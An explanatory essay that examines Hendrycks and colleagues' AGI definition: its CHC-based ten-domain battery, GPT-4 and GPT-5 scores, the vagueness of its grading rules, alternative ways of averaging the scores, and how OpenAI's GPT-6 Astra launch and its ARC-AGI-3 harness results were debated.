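The score covers mental abilities that well-educated people often have. It leaves out professional know-how, motor skills and touch. Hendrycks and colleagues don't offer it as a forecast of automation, and they have separate definitions for AI that could replace workers and for several other kinds of AI they consider strategically important. A system could therefore score 100% and still not meet OpenAI's charter definition, for example because it knew no accountancy or law.

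### How correlations became ten domains

The battery follows the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory arranges human mental abilities in three layers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as remembering a list of words at the bottom. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports nine broad abilities and about 70 narrow ones, though versions of the theory differ.

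Psychologists arrived at these layers through factor analysis, a statistical method that starts from the correlations between people's scores on different tests. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose 1,000 people take tests of vocabulary, general knowledge, mental rotation and paper folding. People who know many words also tend to know many facts, and scores on those two tests correlate at 0.64. Rotation and folding scores also correlate at 0.64, but each verbal test correlates with each spatial test at only 0.32.

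Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would produce this pattern. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor it reflects. In a simple model, the correlation between tests *j* and *k* is

*r*ⱼₖ = *λ*ⱼ × *φ* × *λ*ₖ

where the *λ*s are the two loadings and *φ* is the correlation between the two factors, or 1 if both tests reflect the same factor. If every loading is 0.8, two tests of the same factor should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, as they do here. The figure of 0.32 for the mixed pairs then requires *φ* to be 0.5. Four tests thus reduce to two factors, which a psychologist might name "knowledge" and "visual processing". Because the factors are themselves correlated, analysts who have enough of them can repeat the procedure one layer up and find a general factor.

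Carroll's 1993 book surveyed decades of such studies and proposed the three layers. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals now follow the theory, explicitly or not. This is a good reason to choose it over a made-up list. But the evidence consists of differences between people, so it doesn't show whether the same abilities go together in AI systems. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) also points out that a loading records an association in a fitted model and doesn't identify a mechanism inside anyone's head.

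Hendrycks and colleagues give each of ten domains an equal 10% of the AGI score. They acknowledge a case for giving extra weight to reasoning on unfamiliar problems, since tests of it strongly predict people's performance on other mental tests. They chose equal weights because the same relationship may not hold for AI, but others have disputed this choice.

Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the ten domains from the theory's broad abilities. For example, they merged three kinds of speed into one domain. They also added the generation of images and short videos, which has no close human equivalent because people usually need a tool, such as a pencil or a camera, to show others what they picture. They included this task because they consider turning abstract ideas into new images a critical part of general intelligence today.

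### The scores

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Define a positive externality | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Calculate the chance that a flight has too few seats | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a grid of shapes | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Say whether two short tunes are the same | 2% | 4% |
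| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number from two days ago | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil for one minute | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Say at once which of two numbers is larger | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, but not all of the gain came from better thinking. Twelve of the points came from tasks that involve images or sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not take in. Ten of these were in visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero, and two were in working memory.

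Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. The tester must open a new session before asking about earlier material and disable external tools such as internet search. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) explains that the models stop learning when training ends and start each session afresh. Khoja and Hiscott thought ordinary engineering could probably close every other gap but that this one needed a breakthrough. Khoja is also one of the battery's 33 authors.

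The three points for speed came from reading, writing and arithmetic, which both models do very fast. GPT-5 missed the other seven partly because it was slow with images and sound. The researchers ran it in "Auto" mode, in which OpenAI's software sets how long the model reasons before it answers. The setting matters because unnecessary reasoning counts towards the time limit. A model that reasons for a minute may solve a harder puzzle but miss the point awarded for saying "hello" immediately.

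### Seven points for reasoning

The reasoning domain has five parts.

| Part | Points available | GPT-5 | Required for full points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0 |
| Induction | 4 | 2 | 90th percentile on Raven's matrices, in words and in pictures |
| Theory of mind | 2 | 2 | At least 87.5% on FANToM and 85.4% on ToMBench |
| Planning | 1 | 1 | At least 90% on Natural Plan and on a block-stacking test |
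| Adaptation | 1 | 0 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test |

Deduction means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe. In one example, Mary picks up a can containing mouldy crisps in a supermarket and walks to the till, and the AI has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. In a planning task, the AI has to plan a 14-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights and a meeting with a friend.

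Adaptation was the part GPT-5 failed. In the Wisconsin test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which is the rule, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning, and the person has to notice, drop the old rule and find the new one.

Induction has the most detailed scoring. Raven's Progressive Matrices are grids of shapes with one shape missing, and the test-taker has to work out the pattern and choose the missing piece. The researchers have two private sets of these puzzles, each in pictures and in verbal descriptions. They average the AI's percentile among people over the two sets and convert it to points:

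- below the 50th percentile, 0 points
- from the 50th up to the 90th, 1 point
- at the 90th or above, 2 points

They do this once for the pictures and once for the descriptions, for a total of four points. A system gains a point by rising from the 89th percentile to the 90th, but none by rising from the 51st to the 89th.

The paper doesn't split GPT-5's two points between the verbal and visual versions. But Khoja and Hiscott report that models did worse than most people when shown the pictures, while the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given descriptions and beat most people. That suggests GPT-5 earned both points on the verbal version and none on the visual one. Khoja and Hiscott suspect the models had trouble seeing the puzzles rather than solving them. If so, GPT-5 lost two points because of poor vision in a domain meant to measure reasoning.

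Hendrycks and colleagues write that anyone can assess an AI on their tasks by hand. For induction, an outsider would have to use different matrices, because the two sets are private. This stops companies from training on them, but it also prevents anyone else from repeating this part of the scoring exactly.

### How a tester decides whether to award a point

The appendices give a rule for each part of the battery, and the rules vary a lot in precision. A count of the points that depend on each type of rule gives roughly this result:

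| What the tester relies on | Points | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical cut-off on a named test | 35 | Above 85% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge |
| An exam mark | 9 | A 5 in Advanced Placement Chemistry |
| Sample questions and the tester's judgement | 52 | Hold a natural conversation |
| A mixture | 4 | Recognise and describe images and video clips |

The numerical cut-offs look the most objective. To earn the four points for avoiding made-up answers, a system must give false answers to fewer than 5% of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA, without looking anything up. GPT-5 gave false answers to more than 30%, according to Khoja and Hiscott, so it scored zero. The two points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on each of five tests, including one on reading clocks and one on spatial reasoning, called SPACE. GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, where people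 average 88.9%.

The exam marks come mostly from Advanced Placement (AP) tests, which American high school students take for university credit. The top mark is 5, which about a fifth of test-takers or fewer usually get. Each subject with a 5 earns one point, up to two points each for science, social science and history. A system that knows physics and biology but no chemistry can therefore get full marks for science. It can also get full marks for history without knowing any American history, if it gets a 5 in two of the other three history exams. For writing, a system earns three points by scoring 4 out of 6 on the essay section of the GRE, an American test for postgraduate applicants.

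For about half the battery, the tester has only a description and some sample questions. One asks for a picture of a horse with eight legs. Another, used after the AI has watched *Star Wars*, asks for Darth Vader's midi-chlorian count, and the right answer is that the film doesn't mention it. To test conversation, the tester talks to the AI and decides whether it pauses too long or interrupts too much.

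Some of these tasks, such as recalling a phone number, take little judgment to grade. But the tester still has to interpret the instructions, which call for recall after "48 hours' worth of experiences". For an AI, that could mean two days by the clock, during which nothing might happen, or as much material as a person would take in over two days, which a fast system could process in minutes.

For other tasks, the paper gives no human score to compare with. A system earns a point for fluency if it does at least as well as a typical well-educated adult, for instance at naming round objects for a minute, but the tester has to find or guess that adult's score. If one tester assumes 15 objects and another assumes 25, an AI that names 20 gets the point from only the first. A fast text model would easily beat both figures, but current models are much closer to people at sketching designs or drawing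 circles with a mouse, where the adult score is also missing.

The loosest scoring rules also cover most of the points GPT-5 missed. It fell 43 points short of 100%, and about 30 of those points depend on sample questions and judgement, including all ten for storing memories, seven for speed and four for sound. Whether a later system has reached 100% will therefore depend mainly on the parts of the battery with the fewest numerical criteria.

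### Who the cut-offs represent

The informal definition compares AI with a well-educated adult, but the pass marks correspond to different levels of human performance. The required scores for deduction and theory of mind are at or close to human averages, as are the permitted error rates for transcribing speech. Full marks for induction require a score at the 90th percentile. The 80% required on SPACE is below the human average that Khoja and Hiscott give for the part they tested.

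Mathematics is much harder. Full marks require more than 90% on the algebra problems in the MATH dataset and more than 95% on the geometry problems. Hendrycks and other researchers introduced the dataset in 2021 and reported that a doctoral student in computer science scored about 40% across all its subjects, while a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Full marks for calculus also require solving problems with several variables, which many people with degrees never studied.

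Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, not just somebody with a college degree. Few real people would reach it. The definition can therefore be read in two ways. If a typical graduate would score 85% and an AI scores 90%, with no domain below the graduate's, the AI matches a well-educated adult in the ordinary sense of the words. Someone who goes by the definition's wording could then call it AGI, while someone who goes by the score would have to say it is still ten points short.

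### Passing a test without earning the point

Even where the appendices give a number, it is often not decisive, because many of the rules call a result "sufficient" only "subject to memorization and robustness checks". These checks guard against companies training models on a test's questions or close copies of them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rephrasing the questions or asking similar new ones.

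That is good practice, but the paper doesn't specify how many questions to change, how much to change them, or how far the score may fall. For arithmetic, a system needs more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Suppose it scores 97% on the original questions and 93% after a tester changes the names and numbers. With the same results and the same rule, one tester could fail the system because 93% is below the cut-off, while another could attribute the small drop to chance or clumsier wording and award both points.

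Other rules make a test result necessary but not sufficient. A system can't earn the two points for theory of mind without scoring at least 87.5% on FANToM, a set of questions about who knows what in a conversation, but reaching that score doesn't guarantee the points. Hendrycks and colleagues write that they usually treat datasets this way, and that solving all their sample questions doesn't prove an ability either, so the tester still has to decide whether the AI can do the task in general.

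A necessary cut-off can therefore settle that a system has failed, but not that it has passed. GPT-5 clearly failed on SimpleQA, because its result of more than 30% is far above the 5% cut-off. If a new model got the figure down to 4%, a tester could still check whether it invents biographies of minor politicians, and withhold the points if it did. When a result is sufficient but not necessary, falling short of it doesn't settle that the system has failed. A 5 in AP Chemistry earns the point if the checks go well, but a system that gets a 4 may still know enough chemistry, and a tester could look for other evidence.

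A score of 100% requires every point, so failing one necessary test is enough to show that a system hasn't reached AGI under this definition, while showing that it has requires a favourable judgement on every test. The battery is therefore much better at ruling systems out than at confirming AGI, and in the cases of GPT-4 and GPT-5 it only had to rule them out.

### Different graders, different scores

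Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their tests have "varying levels of precision", but say the descriptions and examples should be clear enough for people to grade AI systems themselves. Different people could then publish different scores, and readers "can decide whether they find the grader's judgment reasonable".

This amounts to admitting that the definition isn't decidable. Two people can accept it, watch the same AI do the same tasks and give it different scores, and the paper doesn't name anyone to decide between them. The paper also reports no measure of grader agreement, so it's unknown how much two careful testers' scores would differ.

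If one tester gave GPT-5 54% and another gave it 60%, both would conclude that it was far from AGI and had no long-term memory. At the top of the scale, though, a one-point difference could decide whether a system reaches the 100% that counts as AGI.

The battery includes about 50 separate pass-or-fail decisions that rest on sample questions and judgement. Suppose a future system is good enough to pass them all, and each tester is strict or careless enough to fail it on one decision in 50, at random. The chance that a tester passes it on every one is

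0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

So about one tester in three would conclude that the system was AGI. Two testers working separately would disagree 46% of the time, even though each got about 98% of the individual decisions right. Real errors wouldn't be independent, since a tester who is strict about voices may also be strict about music, and testers could discuss their decisions. But a threshold at the very top of a long list makes the verdict sensitive to minor disagreements.

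Naming a panel, or counting any score above 95% as AGI, could reduce the problem. Khoja and Hiscott use a similar threshold to estimate how soon AGI, as the paper defines it, might arrive. Khoja gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model that scores above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. With a lower threshold, a system could qualify despite a few disputed points, but also despite failing something important. Testers could still disagree about whether a system scored 95% or 96%.

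### Why the researchers didn't fix a dataset

Hendrycks and colleagues chose to describe tasks rather than provide a fixed set of questions with an answer key, which would have removed most of these disagreements. They insist that their definition is neither a dataset nor an automatic test.

They argue that automatic tests usually cover too little of the ability they are named after. An AI can pass a test of everyday physics by learning the kinds of question in its dataset, then fail on situations the dataset left out. Developers also train towards any popular public test. A description such as "remember the gist of a story" is harder to exploit, because a tester can write a new story. Testers can also switch to better datasets as they appear, so the definition need not go out of date when models master the current ones.

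Scores from different years may not be comparable, as with the living benchmark that Morris and colleagues proposed. But the battery's abilities and their weights stay the same when the questions change, so people who disagree about a total score can find out which ability they disagree about.

The tasks also need little equipment. Someone with a chatbot, a few films and a stopwatch could try much of the battery at home, although the results would depend a good deal on who ran the tests.

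### From 58% to 57%, and nothing since

GPT-5's score has changed once. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), an October paper that proposes a different way to combine the domain scores, cites Hendrycks and colleagues for a total of 58%. The revised paper by Hendrycks and colleagues, from December 2025, gives 57%, as does Khoja and Hiscott's essay, dated 22 October. The revised paper doesn't explain the difference. Many parts of the battery are worth a single point, so a changed verdict on one of them would explain it, as would the correction of an addition error. A one-point change is too small to affect any conclusion about GPT-5, but at the top of the scale it would decide whether a system was AGI.

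Nobody appears to have published a full score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, ten months after the paper came out, Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their project page. The 57% is GPT-5's score, and OpenAI has replaced that model several times since, so it is a poor guide to how current systems would do.

The writer Benjamin Todd guessed in *Do we already have AGI?* (2026) that GPT-5.4 with a good harness would beat GPT-5's score, especially on memory, but doubted that it would reach 100%. He also suspected that a system with 100% might still not be AGI, because some abilities are hard to test. When the newsletter version of Khoja and Hiscott's essay went out again, Khoja added a note saying that the latest models had made him more confident in his forecast, but he didn't give a new score.

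The lack of scores is surprising, since anyone can use the method. Part of the reason may be the work involved. A tester has to run dozens of datasets, watch films with the AI and return after two days to check what it remembers, whereas a company can report a result on a fixed benchmark within hours of a launch. With no official grader, critics could also redo a company's long manual assessment and give a lower score, so the company has little to gain from doing one.

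## Whether the battery score settles the question: averages, weights and tests made for people

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 57% by adding up its points in ten domains worth ten points each. Its scores ranged from 10 for mathematics to 0 for storing new memories. Two people who accept all ten scores can still disagree about the total, because there are many other ways to combine them.

### Changing the weights

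Someone could object to including hearing and speed, since deaf people and slow thinkers can be highly intelligent. GPT-5 got 9 of the 20 points in those two domains. Without them, it has 48 points out of 80, or 60%. Someone else might think memory storage matters most, because an assistant that forgets every conversation can't learn a job. If that domain counts double, GPT-5 has 57 points out of 110, or about 52%.

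The AI researcher François Chollet would probably make a bigger change. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that tests of an AI's generality should leave out acquired knowledge and focus on the abilities it needs to learn new skills. That would exclude general knowledge, and arguably reading, writing and mathematics too. GPT-5 scores 40% on the other seven domains.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe their equal weights as "agnosticism" about which abilities matter most in AI. But the weights also depend on how they divided abilities into domains. According to Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), a 2018 version of the theory behind the battery has about 16 broad abilities. The battery has ten domains, including separate ones for storing memories and retrieving them. If those two were a single domain, GPT-5's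 total would rise to 61%.

| Change to the scoring | GPT-5's total |
|---|---|
| None | 57% |
| Leave out hearing and speed | 60% |
| Count memory storage twice | 52% |
| Merge memory storage and retrieval | 61% |
| Leave out knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics | 40% |

None of these changes makes GPT-5 an AGI. A weighted average reaches 100% only if every domain with any weight does, so people who keep all ten domains will agree about which systems score 100%, whatever weights they choose. They may disagree about which systems pass any lower threshold. For example, a system with full marks in nine domains and half marks for memory storage scores 95% with equal weights, but 91% if memory storage counts double.

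### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

An ordinary average lets strength in one domain make up fully for weakness in another. A system that scores 100% in one domain and 0% in a second has the same average as a system that scores 50% in both. A family of formulas called generalized means can treat the two systems differently:

*M*ₚ = (average of *x*ᵖ)^(1/*p*)

The *x*s are the domain scores, written as fractions, and *p* controls how far strengths can offset weaknesses. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. When *p* is ½, a tester takes the square root of each score, averages the roots and squares the result. The uneven system then gets 25%, while the even one still gets 50%. The lower *p* is, the more the weakest domains count. As *p* falls toward negative infinity, *M*ₚ approaches the lowest score.

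For GPT-5, the square roots of the ten scores add up to about 7.0. Their average is 0.70, and squaring that gives 49%. At *p* = 0 the formula requires dividing by zero, so mathematicians use the value it approaches as *p* nears 0. That value is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because one of its scores is zero.

In October 2025, Fares Fourati's *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* proposed averaging *M*ₚ over all values of *p* from −1 to 1 as a compromise. This gives scores of 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Fourati used an earlier total of 58% for GPT-5, and replaced zeros with one in a million so that a single zero wouldn't wipe out the whole score. The same calculation with the revised domain scores gives about 23%.

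Fourati argues that mental abilities depend on one another, as reasoning does on working memory, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to agree, since they compare a mind to an engine, which is "ultimately constrained by its weakest components". That comparison fits Fourati's method better than their own, which averages scores and so could rate an engine at 90% even if it had no fuel pump and could not run.

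Fourati also points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and that these results are closer to the model's 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and someone who preferred the ordinary average could probably find a benchmark on which GPT-5 scored close to 58%.

A more serious problem is that Fourati's measure is extremely sensitive to small changes in the lowest score. Suppose a tester gives GPT-5 one point for memory storage because it remembered a user's preferences. Its ordinary total rises from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean jumps from zero to 49% and Fourati's average from 23% to 48%. A system with full marks in the other nine domains and none for memory storage would get only about 38% on Fourati's average. It would rank below GPT-5 with its one extra point, despite being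 at least as good in every other domain and far better in most.

The strictest averages also give strange results for people. A deaf person who was perfect in every other domain would have a geometric mean of zero. Applying the same method within each domain, as Fourati does in an appendix, makes the problem worse. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19%, mainly because it failed a card-sorting test worth one point. By the same method, a person who can't tell which of two notes is higher would score about 25% for hearing, even with full marks for everything else in that domain.

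Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable and that their total score could mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero for memory storage, and write that "a form of 'amnesia'" would severely limit it. They therefore recommend publishing the ten domain scores alongside the total. This is good advice, since a system with 90% in every domain would have the same total without that weakness. But a law or contract that takes effect when a system reaches AGI requires a yes-or-no answer, and the ten scores provide one only if somebody has already written a rule for combining them.

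### Whether human tests measure the same thing in machines

The discussion so far has taken the domain scores at face value. A person's score on a shape-pattern puzzle is informative because people who are good at such puzzles tend to be good at other kinds of reasoning. This may not be true of a machine. As *On the Measure of Intelligence* points out, a developer can work out how to solve a type of intelligence-test question and write the method into a program, much as Thomas Evans did with ANALOGY in the 1960s. The program's score then mostly reflects the developer's intelligence.

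*Measurement Without Validity* lists several kinds of evidence that a test measures what it is meant to. The test should cover the whole ability. Its results should match an outside measure of that ability and correlate with tests of related abilities, but not with tests of unrelated ones. Psychologists have collected such evidence about people for more than a century. Hendrycks and colleagues scored only two models, far too few to calculate how the ten domains correlate in AI.

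Ilić and Gignac had enough models to look for correlations, though on different tests. They used a public website's results for 591 language models on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people. One general factor accounted for 66% of the variation between models, compared with the usual 40% to 50% in people. A model that does well on one of these tests is therefore very likely to do well on the others.

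The narrower abilities matched the human pattern less closely. Ilić and Gignac expected four factors, based on the theory of human intelligence: reasoning, mathematical knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. A statistical model with those four factors didn't produce a usable result. They found the general factor and one smaller factor that combined reading with knowledge. If the battery merged its reading and writing domain with general knowledge, GPT-5's total would fall to 53%, because it did very well at both and they would count as one domain.

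This isn't strong evidence that AI abilities have a different structure from human ones. Reading and knowledge are hard to separate in people too, and Ilić and Gignac cite a study of 6,701 schoolchildren in which the two abilities correlated at 0.91. The lack of a separate reasoning factor may come from the choice of tests. Two of the three reasoning tests consisted of mathematics problems, and none of the 12 tests used pictures or spatial puzzles.

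The number of factors also depends on which models and tests researchers choose. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. The pattern may be changing over time. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found that a single factor explained 92% of the variation on four tests for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for models released after September 2024, when companies began to train models specifically to reason. If the drop is real, a high score on one test has become a worse guide to scores on the others. But the first group contained eight models and the second only four, so the drop could easily be due to chance.

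Krakauer also explains why models are unlike a sample of people. Companies train models on much of the same text, build each one to improve on earlier ones, and aim for high scores on well-known tests. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 18, reading and arithmetic scores correlate strongly because older pupils are better at both, and newer models are likewise better at nearly everything. When Krakauer adjusted for release date in a group of 19 models, the general factor's share on five tests fell from 90% to 77%. That is still high, but shared training text could explain some of what remains.

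Psychologists disagree about what the general factor means, even in people. Some think it reflects a single capacity, such as the speed or efficiency of the brain. Others think test scores correlate because different tests draw on some of the same mental processes, or because having one ability makes it easier to develop others. For example, a child who reads well can learn more mathematics from books. If abilities correlate because of how children grow up, there is little reason to expect the same correlations in a system that learned in a completely different way.

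The battery is less exposed to this problem than an ordinary intelligence test because it tests each ability separately. A tester who inferred from GPT-5's excellent mathematics that it has a good memory would be badly wrong, but the battery makes that inference unnecessary.

A different objection is that in psychology "general intelligence" refers to the correlations between abilities, not to how many abilities someone has. *Defining Intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) defines AGI similarly, as what AI systems' results on different tasks have in common. On this definition, weak and strong models can both show general intelligence, so there is no level at which a system becomes AGI. This is a reasonable way to study AI, but it isn't what most people mean when they ask whether AGI has arrived.

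The clearest failures of human tests on AI come from personality questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that three language models given a standard questionnaire tended to agree with statements and also with their opposites. Their answers could look consistent by the usual statistical measure even though they didn't group into the five personality traits that the questionnaire measures in people. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), which gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models, also warns that the dimensions on which people differ may not apply cleanly to AI. The battery is less vulnerable to this problem because its questions mostly have right answers, so a model can't pass by agreeing with everything.

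*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) objects more broadly that it is an "ontological error" to treat an AI's score on a human test as a measure of a human-like trait without first checking that the test works on AI. One of its co-authors, Olawale Salaudeen, also helped write the battery.

How far this objection applies depends on the task. A system that accurately transcribes speech over background noise has that ability, whatever method it uses. But hardly anyone needs to complete grids of shapes, so a high score on Raven's matrices matters only if it is a sign of something else. Hendrycks and colleagues limit their claim about the matrices to abstract reasoning and don't treat them as a strong sign of overall intelligence. Even this narrower claim needs evidence that models which do well on the matrices can also find the rule behind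 other unfamiliar problems.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates the theory's origins from how Hendrycks and colleagues used it. Psychologists developed the theory to explain human abilities, so nobody could have designed it to make a particular AI pass or fail. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose how to adapt and weight the tests, and decades of research on people can't show that those choices were right for AI.

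### Notes, search and the zero for memory

GPT-5's most striking result is its score of zero for storing memories. Recalling a phone number two days later directly tests a useful ability, but the result depends on what the system may use. If the rules' ban on external tools covers saved files, a product that saved the number to a file and looked it up correctly would still get no points.

Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", meaning that a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. For example, a model that can't remember earlier sessions may be given a huge amount of text to read at the start of each new one. They argue that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and doesn't work for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. Another example is searching for facts online, which hides a model's inability to recall reliably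 what it learned in training and can't replace a lasting record of its own experiences.

A human parallel supports the view that an AI's use of notes shouldn't count as memory. A patient with severe amnesia may use a diary to tell a doctor what happened on Tuesday, but the doctor wouldn't conclude that the patient's memory had recovered. Psychologists also forbid notes in memory tests, so letting an AI use them would make the comparison with people unfair.

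*a bad definition of agi*, an October 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the rule is arbitrary. Hendrycks and colleagues let GPT-5 write out its reasoning before answering, which arguably uses its strength in writing to make up for a weakness in logic, but they didn't let it use external tools. The post adds that high cost can't be the criterion for a workaround, since training a language model is also enormously expensive.

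The post also objects to the assumption that a mind must be a single unit. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, members of an alien species are about as clever as wolves on their own, but four or five together form one intelligent person. An AI could similarly consist of parts that are unimpressive separately, so testing it with one part switched off would be a poor way to find out how intelligent the whole system is.

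Written reasoning does differ from a file of notes, because the model produces the reasoning itself during the task, much as a person thinks aloud, whereas the notes are stored outside the model and have to be found again. But Hendrycks and colleagues make this distinction harder to maintain when they suggest that a real long-term memory might be, for example, a module that stores experiences by continually adjusting the numbers inside the model. Such a module could also be an add-on, and it isn't obvious why an add-on that stores a phone number as changes to those numbers should earn points when one that stores it as text doesn't.

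One possible reason is that learning changes what a person notices and does without their having to look anything up deliberately. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before thinking of any particular earlier case. A system that relies on notes has to detect that it needs one, find it among thousands and read it in time. Testers could measure the practical effect of this difference by giving one system notes and another a built-in memory, then comparing them over months of the same work. If the system with notes did just as well, the zero would reflect how it was built and be a poor guide to what it could do.

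Until somebody does that, the answer depends on why someone is asking. A scientist who wants to know whether a model can learn from experience should take the notes away, but an employer should leave them in, because employees use notes too. Google DeepMind's 2026 protocol is closer to the employer's approach, since it tests a whole product with its built-in tools. The same assistant could fail the battery's memory tests and pass Google DeepMind's. The choice matters beyond memory, since the harness also affects scores on ARC-AGI-3.

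If notes earned GPT-5 all ten points for memory storage, its ordinary total would rise from 57% to 67%, and Fourati's stricter average would rise from 23% to about 61%. Fourati's average was meant to give a more realistic picture of general intelligence, but it makes the score depend heavily on an unresolved argument about one domain.

### What the domain results can settle

The individual results are much better established than the total because they don't depend on the choice of weights or average. Under the stated conditions, GPT-5 couldn't carry information from one session to the next, and it made up answers to obscure questions too often to earn the points for accuracy. These results are also more useful than the total to someone deciding whether to trust the model with a particular job.

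GPT-5 also scores below 100% under every scoring method considered here, including the one that allows notes. The total is less useful for measuring how close it came. GPT-5's score ranges from 0% to 67% depending on the method, and none of these scores shows how long it would take to reach 100%, because the last few points could take much longer to gain than the first fifty.

The choice of scoring rules will matter more as systems improve. Suppose a future system gets full marks in nine domains but can store memories only by keeping notes. Under the current rules it scores 90%, the same as the amnesiac system that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about. If notes are allowed and work perfectly, it scores 100% and counts as AGI. Two people who agree about everything the system can do could therefore disagree about whether it is AGI.

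## GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: one system put to each definition

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Within a week, some prominent people had said it was AGI, others that it wasn't, and others that the question had no answer. Newer models have followed, but this episode is unusually well documented, so it is a good case for applying the definitions to a real system.

### Several answers from one company

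Axios reports that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". He thought people might later date the creation of AGI to about this model, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Brockman told reporters that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He also said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," but OpenAI made no formal declaration.

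Until that April, a formal declaration of AGI could have led to the end of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler concludes that Brockman was treating AGI as a marketing term.

Brockman was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He called AGI "this blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. He didn't propose an operational definition of AGI, though he praised Alan Turing for replacing the vague question of whether a machine is intelligent with a test of whether people can tell it from a human in conversation.

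Other executives gave different answers. About a week before the launch, TIME reported Sam Altman saying that OpenAI hadn't quite reached AGI but would have an internal system he was willing to call AGI by the end of 2026. Around the same time, Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. Both remarks appear in Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese article on why people still won't call GPT-6 AGI. On the podcast Sources, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", according to Information Age.

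These executives run the same company and can presumably see much the same unpublished results, so they probably differ because they have different thresholds in mind, rather than different evidence. Chen's 80% requires a scale with a known end point, which OpenAI's charter doesn't provide.

Huxiu treats the disagreement as proof that AGI hasn't arrived, because its actual arrival would end the argument. But the term is vague enough that people could keep arguing about it long after machines had met most of its definitions.

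On 6 September Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" without defining it. Nvidia sells OpenAI many of its chips, so Huang had a commercial interest in the claim. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Walsh was judging Astra by whether it matched every human mental ability, a far stricter standard than Brockman's "most people's AGI threshold".

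### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

Much of the argument was about ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI plays unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. It has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gives two scores for Astra on the same set of games, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness. In ARC Prize's standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model keeps only the notes it has written between requests. The other harness also preserves the model's reasoning, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses earlier parts of a long game.

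Astra's score depended more on the harness than on how long the model reasoned. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% when the harness preserved its working. With the standard harness, it scored 35.2% at that setting and 62.7% at the highest. The better result also cost less, at about $19,000 for the full run compared with $26,000.

OpenAI's launch table lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote describes the changed settings only for Astra, so the two scores may not be directly comparable.

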